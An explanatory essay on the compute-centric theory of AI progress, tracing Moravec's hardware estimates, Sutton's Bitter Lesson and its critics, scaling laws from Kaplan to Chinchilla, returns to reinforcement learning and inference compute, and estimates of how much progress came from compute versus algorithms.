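# The Compute-Centric Theory of AI Progress and the Problem of Measuring Advanced AI

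## What does the compute-centric theory claim, and where does it come from?

The compute-centric theory of AI progress holds that growth in computing power explains much of the recent gains in AI capabilities. Versions of it go back to 1976, when most people in the field thought the hard part of building AI was writing down knowledge and rules of reasoning in symbols. The theory matters for measuring AI because, if ability comes largely from a general resource that developers can buy, systems may improve at many things at once, and faster than anyone can write tests for them.

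"Compute" means the number of arithmetic operations that a job takes, or the hardware that performs them. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Older writing gives speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

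Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and rewards for good results are used to adjust the weights. Training compute is the computation used in all of these stages. Inference is the use of the finished model, and inference compute is the computation used to produce its answers, which rises when the model reasons for longer. To compare systems, researchers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

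The claim that compute drives AI may mean any of three things, which need different evidence. The necessity claim is the weakest. It holds that a given ability requires some minimum amount of compute, however clever the program, and a program that reached the ability with less would refute it. The historical claim is that compute explains most of the progress so far, more than better ideas or better data do. Establishing it requires estimating how much each contributed. The predictive claim, which only successful forecasts can support, is that ability is a regular function of compute, so that anyone who knows what hardware the next few years will bring can work out what AI will be able to do.

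### Moravec's arithmetic

Moravec made the necessity claim in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), when the computers in AI laboratories were slower than a cheap calculator is today. He pointed out that intelligence has evolved more than once. An octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans was something like a hydra, can work out how to get a lobster out of a corked bowl. He took this as a sign that intelligence need not be so hard to build, given enough nerve tissue or its equivalent. He compared the problem to flight. Without a strong engine, an inventor has to get every detail of the wing right, but "with enough power anything will fly", and the refinements can come later.

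To find out how much power, he started with the eye. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated its signal as a picture of a million pixels, renewed ten times a second. Anatomists knew roughly how deep a layer of neurons has to be to apply one simple operation, such as edge detection, to the whole picture. The visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as that. If the cortex works as hard as the retina does, then the visual system performs

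1,000 operations × 10 pictures a second = 10,000 whole-picture operations a second.

The PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories at the time, took at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which scales to 160 seconds for a million pixels. Multiplying 160 by 10,000 gives a shortfall of a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec divided this by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture, and got a factor of about 100,000.

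He then made another estimate by counting states instead of pixels. On this measure, a device computes to the extent that its next state is hard to predict, so a rock hardly computes at all. A PDP-10 can move into any of about 2<sup>27</sup> states in a microsecond, which is 27 million bits a second. A brain with 40 billion neurons, each of which fires or stays silent every thousandth of a second, handles 40 trillion bits a second, again about a million times as much. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure counts how varied a device's behaviour could be and ignores whether any of it is useful, so a random noise generator would score well.

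Moravec based the date on prices. The cost of an electronic component had fallen tenfold every five years, and he expected the microprocessor to speed this up, with a hundredfold fall in the next five years and a tenfold fall in the five after that. A million dollars already bought a thousand small machines, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. He expected the same sum to buy the equivalent of a million by about 1986, enough to match a human being. The forecast was badly wrong. It implied that a computer of 1 MIPS, slightly faster than a PDP-10, would cost about a dollar, but by Moravec's own later figures one still cost $1,000 in 1990.

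*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) had already pointed out a different weakness. This short note comes from the Stanford files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, and is presumably his own work. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy thought this "simply false", and argued from Moravec's own numbers. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, for one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed were the only thing missing, he could already have demonstrated human vision in slow motion.

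That objection rules out the idea that compute is sufficient, but it is weaker against the claim that compute is necessary. Moravec had also argued that faster machines let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and a researcher who waits two days for each picture will not try many schemes. McCarthy believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, which contradicts the necessity claim. But he also granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

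Twenty-two years later Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, did the sum again, with three decades of computer vision to draw on. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Programs for robot vision need about 100 instructions for one such detection. So

100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

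The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Computer performance was then doubling every 12 to 18 months, so Moravec concluded that machines of this power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

The parts of this estimate vary widely in quality. The retina figure is the soundest because it is based on working programs that do roughly what the tissue does. The price forecast has also held up. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 at $1,599, performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is similar in size to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, though the units differ slightly.

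The step from retina to brain is a guess. Moravec multiplied by 100,000, based on volume. By his own counts, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have meant multiplying by 1,000, which gives 1 million MIPS, about the same as his 1976 estimate. He checked his figure for the brain against IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. To reconcile the two, he supposed that Kasparov could use a thirtieth of his brainpower for chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

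The 100 million MIPS figure refers to the speed needed to run a mind, not the compute needed to train one. Moravec expected large computers "at the factory" to do the learning and cheaper machines to run copies of the result, much as developers now train a model and then serve it.

Moravec's 1998 paper claims that AI not only needs computing power but has historically advanced with it. AI programs, he wrote, get better about as fast as the people who write them get faster machines. His evidence was AI's disappointing progress between 1960 and 1990. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful over that period, but the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, because AI groups multiplied and bought smaller machines. After 1990, the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print and transcribe speech.

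Chess works as a rough control. Computer companies lent chess programmers their biggest machines throughout the drought, and chess programs' ratings rose steadily from about 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997. The contrast suggests that more computing power helped, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it. Moravec noted that progress in chess also took "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, and careful tuning, alongside a ten-million-fold increase in the lines of play that a machine could examine.

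### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) explains why hardware should matter so much to AI progress when researchers spend their careers on ideas, and its explanation has become a kind of creed in the field. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for that work.

In Sutton's explanation, the compute available to a researcher hardly changes over the life of one project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This works, and it is satisfying. But the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so vastly more compute is available a little later. By then the hand-built knowledge has made the program complicated in ways that stop it from using the extra compute. A simpler method that can use the compute then overtakes it. He names two families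 of such methods: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

He takes four fields as his evidence. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Kasparov relied on massive, deep search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, though the winning programs also played against themselves to learn how good a position was. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Deep learning has since continued this shift toward more computation. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learn their own features have replaced those programs.

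Sutton's essay makes a particular form of the historical claim, about which methods do best as compute grows. It contains no curve, date or estimate of how much of the gain came from hardware. His four cases are real, but he chose them with hindsight, and he gives no rule for deciding what counts as built-in human knowledge.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took up this point about a week later in his reply, *A Better Lesson*. The most celebrated vision systems of the day were convolutional networks, which people had designed to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. A network that had to learn to do this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and training procedure, and they label the images. Brooks called it sleight of hand to leave this work out of the account, since the human ingenuity has only moved elsewhere. The systems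 did worse where nobody had built in the relevant knowledge. One network classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no driver makes, because stop signs are red.

Sutton had already conceded part of this in his essay, where he notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain built-in invariances. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said more explicitly that "you need fancy algorithms", so long as they scale with computation. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the essays' titles suggest. Both men think human ideas are indispensable, and Sutton holds that the ideas worth having are those that turn additional compute into additional ability. Neither essay supports the cruder version of the theory, in which additional compute is enough by itself.

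### Do language models follow the lesson?

Sutton doubts that large language models are the lesson's greatest success, though they look like it and people have often cited the essay as a reason to build bigger ones. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that the models make use of massive computation, but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. On that view, text from the internet is like opening theory in chess, which helps a great deal at first and then runs out.

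He also objects that pretraining shows a model what a person said in some situation but gives it no goal in the world against which its answers could turn out to be wrong. The weights then stay fixed after training, he argues, so the model learns nothing lasting from use. Developers generate synthetic data to get past the limits of internet data, but on the Sequoia Capital podcast he called this "a big mistake" because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. His former student Khurram Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good.

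According to *强化学习之父* (金, 2026), Sutton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2026 that the industry confuses the scale of its computing with intelligence. In the same week he announced that he was leaving the startup Keen Technologies to found his own company, Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Oak Lab aims to build an agent that learns continually on about 20 watts. Brooks had used the same figure against Sutton in 2019, when he compared the brain's 20 watts with the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car's computers consumed.

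Patel doubted that language models are the wrong place to start. They had by then won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he suggested that RL had given them the kind of goal Sutton said they lacked. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because it consists of working out consequences, whereas facts about the physical world have to be learned from experience. He accepted that researchers can in principle start with human knowledge and add scalable learning later, but said that in practice those who do so get locked into that approach and lose. Patel later argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitation and RL complement each other.

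So far, the evidence favors Patel. RL on top of a pretrained model is now an ordinary stage of training, and it works. Sutton's alternative has produced much less. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports his admission that he cannot yet present large-scale examples because there is no reliable method of continual learning. He may still be right in the longer run.

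The exchange exposes a problem with the lesson: investors and governments cannot use it to predict whether language models will keep improving as they grow or be displaced by systems that learn from experience. Continued improvement would confirm the lesson because language models scale with compute, and Sutton says their displacement would be another instance of it. He seems relaxed about this, and described the lesson to Patel as "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", which need not hold for the next seventy years.

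### Albanie's two points

Samuel Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* calls the theory the "Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie used to design neural networks for computer vision at Oxford, and spent months building clever assumptions about images into their structure. In early 2021, a simple system with far more pretraining compute outperformed his networks. This is one researcher's experience, but it bears on Brooks's objection because the human ideas built into the networks did not make up for having less compute.

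Albanie makes the historical claim, crediting Moravec and Sutton, and leans towards the predictive one. He writes that the hardware due in the next few years dwarfs that of 2025, so if Moravec was right about the pace of AI, no plateau is near. He gives no figure for this progress. His prediction is also in some tension with his observation that more compute keeps giving systems new kinds of abilities. If those abilities arrive as surprises, someone could know exactly how much compute will be available and still not know what the machines will be good at. Predictive claims with formulas come from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute, size and data, and from forecasting models such as Tom Davidson's.

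He also argues that the fields that made the theory persuasive all had an easy way to measure performance. A chess program wins or loses, and its results give it a rating on the same scale as human players. Anyone can compare a speech recogniser's transcript with what the speaker said. Each system did one job, so one test was enough.

Albanie now works on evaluating AI systems that do many different jobs, with tests that remain, in his phrase, "parochially specific". Judging their output takes experts, such as a poet for a poem or an expensive lawyer for legal reasoning. He describes looking at a model's proposed change to the code for a large training run and wondering whether it is a brilliant improvement or contains a timing fault that will show up only after seventy-two hours. A marking scheme written in advance doesn't help much with that. He compares it to grading exams at two in the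 morning, when a wrong answer is quick to mark but a correct answer reached by an unforeseen route holds up the grading.

The range of subjects that evaluators must test also keeps growing. Recognising handwritten digits was once a respectable test of an AI system. Albanie's list of what evaluators must now cover ranges from correct comma use to international diplomacy, the world economy and the development of AI itself.

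## How does more compute make a model better?

The predictive version of the compute theory relies on scaling laws, which researchers fit to many small training runs and then use to forecast a large one. These laws are best at forecasting pretraining loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, on average, in text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −ln p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p approaches 0. An average loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 13.5%.

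A developer can lower the loss with a larger model or with more text, and both cost compute. To process one token, a model with N parameters (another name for its weights) does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore costs

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

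### Size or data?

With C fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text. The first influential advice on how to split the budget came from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all LLMs, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When the budget was split well, loss fell in proportion to C<sup>−0.05</sup>, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by about 0.89. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. This was good early evidence for the compute theory, because changing the network's shape helped so much less than increasing the budget.

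"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that the number of parameters (N) should grow with compute (C) as C<sup>0.73</sup>, and the number of training tokens (D) only as C<sup>0.27</sup>. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model more than five times as large but use slightly less than twice as much text. Developers followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG was trained on 270 billion.

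Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that these models were far too large for their budgets. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. One followed the training curves of models of fixed size, another compared models of different sizes at equal compute, and the third fitted a formula to the final losses:

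L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. A and B set the size of the penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from the fit.

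The three methods gave roughly the same result, that size and data should grow in equal proportion, each as about C<sup>0.5</sup>. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion), on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a slightly different mix of text, but the gap is large. Chinchilla also took less compute to run.

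Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. This explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 runs. They tracked the exponent a in N ∝ C<sup>a</sup>:

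| Set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Also counting the last layer's operations | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had corrected for batch size, the amount of text in each training step. The last layer of a model turns its internal state into a probability for every possible token. Leaving this layer out understates compute by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warmup was so long that the smallest models needed extra text to finish it. As a result, their best data budgets looked too large, and the best model size seemed to rise too steeply with compute.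 The decay schedule accounted for only 0.03 of the gap.

These errors were all in small models that cost very little to train. Developers extrapolated from them and built the largest models of 2020 to 2022 at several times the right size. This is a reason for some caution about any law extrapolated from small experiments to large ones, including the law that replaced the earlier one.

Chinchilla's own formula needed a repair too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that its published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had trained on 20. The confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The researchers, at the institute Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a chart in the paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They found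 two faults. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged its errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early, and the paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. DeepMind's researchers confirmed the first fault. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as the other two methods did.

### What ten times the compute buys

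The best split is the point where moving a little compute from size to data, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative to zero, with D = C/6N, puts that point where αA/N<sup>α</sup> = βB/D<sup>β</sup>. Solving for N gives N ∝ C<sup>β/(α+β)</sup>, which is C<sup>0.51</sup> with the corrected constants. For two budgets a factor of ten apart, the formula gives:

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above E | Predicted loss |
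|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 96 billion | 1.74 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 312 billion | 5.34 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.048, or 2.4%. The average probability the model gives to the right token rises from 14.1% to 14.8%.

The reduction is small relative to the total loss because most of that loss is E, which no amount of compute can remove. The larger run removes a third of the rest. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the difference of 0.048 per token adds up to 48, so the larger model gives the whole passage a probability e<sup>48</sup> times as high, or more than 10<sup>20</sup> times. Both losses are extrapolated from much smaller models, and the standard error on E alone is 0.03, so the third decimal place means little.

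Few developers now follow the split exactly, because it gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers train some models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to serve than a larger one. The formula may change as well. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula makes size and data depend on each other, and its errors are mostly lower. The improvement depends heavily on which runs are used to fit the formula. On far extrapolations, its error was about a sixth of Chinchilla's in one test and barely different in another.

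### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

People don't use a model for its loss, and abilities often seem to arrive all at once. Much of this comes from the way tests score answers. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and a model's success at each step improves steadily:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
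| 99% | 82% |

A developer who trained only the first and last of these models would report a new ability.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google listed abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and called them emergent. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring rule. On arithmetic problems, scores jumped as models got larger when only exact answers counted, but the same models' scores rose smoothly when nearly correct answers got partial credit.

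That mostly settled the narrow question of what a sudden jump in a score shows. The jump is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but abilities are still hard to forecast. Predicting the jump requires knowing how success at each step depends on the loss, and the loss is an average over all kinds of text, of which arithmetic is a tiny part. Exact-match scoring also matters outside benchmarks, since an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. The dispute does not resolve the tension in Albanie's essay between predictable compute and unpredictable abilities.

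### Reinforcement learning

Until 2024, more compute mostly meant more pretraining. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it with RL, rewarding the chains of thought that worked. The announcement included two charts plotting o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, against training compute and against the compute o1 used while answering. In both, accuracy rose steadily with each constant-factor increase in compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes.

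Predicting the return on RL took another year and a great deal of hardware. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the problem. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and they measured its success rate R on problems held back from training. A power law fitted poorly, partly because a success rate cannot go above 100%, so they used an S-shaped curve:

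R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

C is the compute spent on RL, R<sub>0</sub> is the success rate before RL starts, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited RL. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A and B are unrelated to the constants with the same names in Chinchilla's formula. In their largest experiment, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the actual results followed the forecast closely.

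The ceiling, A, depended on the recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. No amount of extra compute would have produced that gain under the old recipe. Some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more, a pattern for which Khatri and colleagues cite the bitter lesson. A larger model did better still, passing the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the RL compute that model used. The forecasts are for new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they give little evidence of how far the skill carries over to other work.

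Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that RL scales badly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a paper from November 2025, he compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts. Using 100 times more compute while answering raised o1's accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times more compute to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. A later OpenAI chart fits this, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across o1 and its successor o3.

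Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates put the same gain at about 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, or about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. On this account, RL has looked like good value only because it started so small. If RL adds 1% to the cost of training, using ten times more of it brings the total to only about 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the point of equal costs in July 2025.

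Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that a few dots on charts with unlabelled axes are limited evidence for this. It adds that better algorithms change the slope, which was more than twice as steep for the best recipe in Khatri and colleagues' study as for a common older one. Ord's ratio between the two charts seems sound as a description of o1. The millionfold figure is much weaker, because it comes from multiplying that ratio by a rough estimate from other systems and assuming that RL methods do not improve.

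Results from 2026 show that RL still improves models as compute grows, but how long this will continue is unclear. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model around log-linear gains, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, and aimed to sustain them over thousands of steps. Meta described "smooth, predictable gains" from RL in its Muse Spark model, according to Fortune (2026). A log-linear trend has no ceiling, unlike Khatri and colleagues' curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two and found that both fit the observed results almost perfectly, because most runs end long before a ceiling would show. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. That range is useful for planning a training run but much too small for forecasting the next few years.

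Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was right. A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest RL budget, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. The best share of compute to spend on RL grew with the total compute budget, from 5% to 32% in their 20-million-parameter model. RL improved weakly pretrained models only a little, which is some evidence against Sutton's view that imitating people is the wrong place to start. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern, but nobody has published such a test at the scale of the leading models.

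The chess models also provide evidence in a dispute about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose its existing good answers more often. On easy puzzles, RL mostly did the latter. On hard ones, it raised the probability of correct moves that the models had almost never chosen before, but also of some wrong moves. The models' accuracy on the first try improved much more than their chance of finding a solution in 16 tries, which stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

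### Longer reasoning

More inference compute can raise a model's score without changing its weights. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts gave 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts gave 93%. OpenAI also tested a version of o1 with extra training in programming on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, the limit for contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

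RL and inference compute are hard to separate because RL makes long reasoning productive. Ord compared two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7. RL brought a modest gain when outputs were the same length, but most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. A developer pays for training once but pays for those extra tokens at every use, and Ord concludes that running costs will rise steeply with further progress.

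Epoch AI agrees with Ord about the long outputs but doubts that their cost will last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, took OpenAI's o4-mini 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December. The price fell only about threefold over those eight months, because GPT-5.2 costs more per token. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Ord is right about what a new ability costs when it first appears, but that cost seems to be temporary.

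### Is training compute the right variable?

RL and longer reasoning strengthen the broad theory because they are two more ways to turn compute into ability, with fairly regular returns. They weaken the version that treats total training compute as the measure of a model. By Ord's estimate, RL added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, yet their scores rose greatly. The same o1 model could score 74% or 93% on the same exam, depending on how many attempts it made and how the final answer was chosen. Even in Shen and colleagues' small chess experiments, predicting a score required knowing the model's size, the amount of pretraining text, the pretraining loss and the RL compute. A forecaster who knows only a model's total training FLOP lacks most of this information and doesn't know how long the model will be given to reason.

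## How much of recent progress came from compute, and how much from algorithms and data?

According to the historical version of the compute theory, compute accounts for the largest share of past AI progress. Nobody can observe that share directly, because developers have both bought more compute and improved their methods nearly every year, so a new model usually has both advantages over an old one. Researchers have to estimate how much worse the new model would have been without one of them. Some researchers estimate that compute accounts for most of the progress, and others that it accounts for less than half.

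### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much training compute it saves. The term then covers any change that lets developers reach the same performance with less training compute, including new architectures and optimizers, and most estimates also count better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as a leftward shift in the curve of ability against training compute.

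Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It finds from the scaling curve for its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10<sup>26</sup> divided by 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 3.3. Davidson guesses that companies use a calculation like this to get the "10x/year efficiency gains" he has heard rumours of.

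Effective compute combines the two factors. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year. In Davidson's example training compute tripled and efficiency rose 3.3-fold, so effective compute rose tenfold. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and each factor's share of the growth is its share of the total logarithm:

compute's share = ln(growth in compute) / [ln(growth in compute) + ln(gain in efficiency)]

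Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a typical figure for leading models in recent years. The logarithm of 4.5 is 1.50. If efficiency improves threefold a year, its logarithm is 1.10, and compute's share is 1.50/2.60, or 58%. Larger efficiency gains reduce the share:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 58% |
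| 6-fold | 27-fold | 46% |
| 9-fold | 41-fold | 41% |
| 50-fold | 225-fold | 28% |

On this definition, compute accounts for most of the growth whenever it grows faster than efficiency does. The historical claim therefore depends on whether efficiency improves by more or less than about 4.5-fold a year, and published estimates fall on both sides. Compute's share also depends on how much compute developers buy. If they all stopped adding compute, its share of further growth would be zero, though their models would need as much of it as before.

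### Estimates from past models

Later work usually starts from an estimate based on language models published between 2012 and 2023. Researchers collected more than 200 results on standard text datasets and fitted a scaling law like Chinchilla's, with extra terms that allowed parameters and tokens to become more valuable over time. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of slightly less than threefold a year. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months, or a gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. They concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms had. This is the best evidence for the historical claim, though it covers only pretraining and ends in 2023.

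The method has a weakness. Compute and publication date rise together, so a statistical fit can credit much of the same improvement to either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this by comparing models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. (Albanie is one of the authors.) They began with a single ability score for each of 179 models, estimated from results on 38 benchmarks by the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then assumed that

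C = k ln F + b

where C is the ability score, F is training compute in FLOP, k is the number of points a model gains when compute rises by one unit on the logarithmic scale, and b is the quality of the recipe.

To find k, they used three families of Meta's open models: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each has four models of different sizes that share the same algorithms and data, so the differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and among the most capable models of their day it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

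e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6.

The same figures allow a rough check on compute. The best models' scores rose by 0.55 points a year, and better recipes account for about 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.25 comes from compute, which is about 46% of the total, as in the second row of the table above. With k at 0.168, this implies that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year.

The central estimate looks much firmer than it is, because k varies a good deal from one family to another:

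| Family used to find k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means that extra compute added little ability, so the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to recipes. Ho and colleagues do not know why k was so low for LLaMA 3.1 and are suspicious of the result, but they had no good reason to exclude it. Compute explains slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute if k comes from LLaMA 2, but only a third if it comes from LLaMA 3.1. These estimates rest on twelve models from one company, which is too little evidence to settle what has driven progress across the field.

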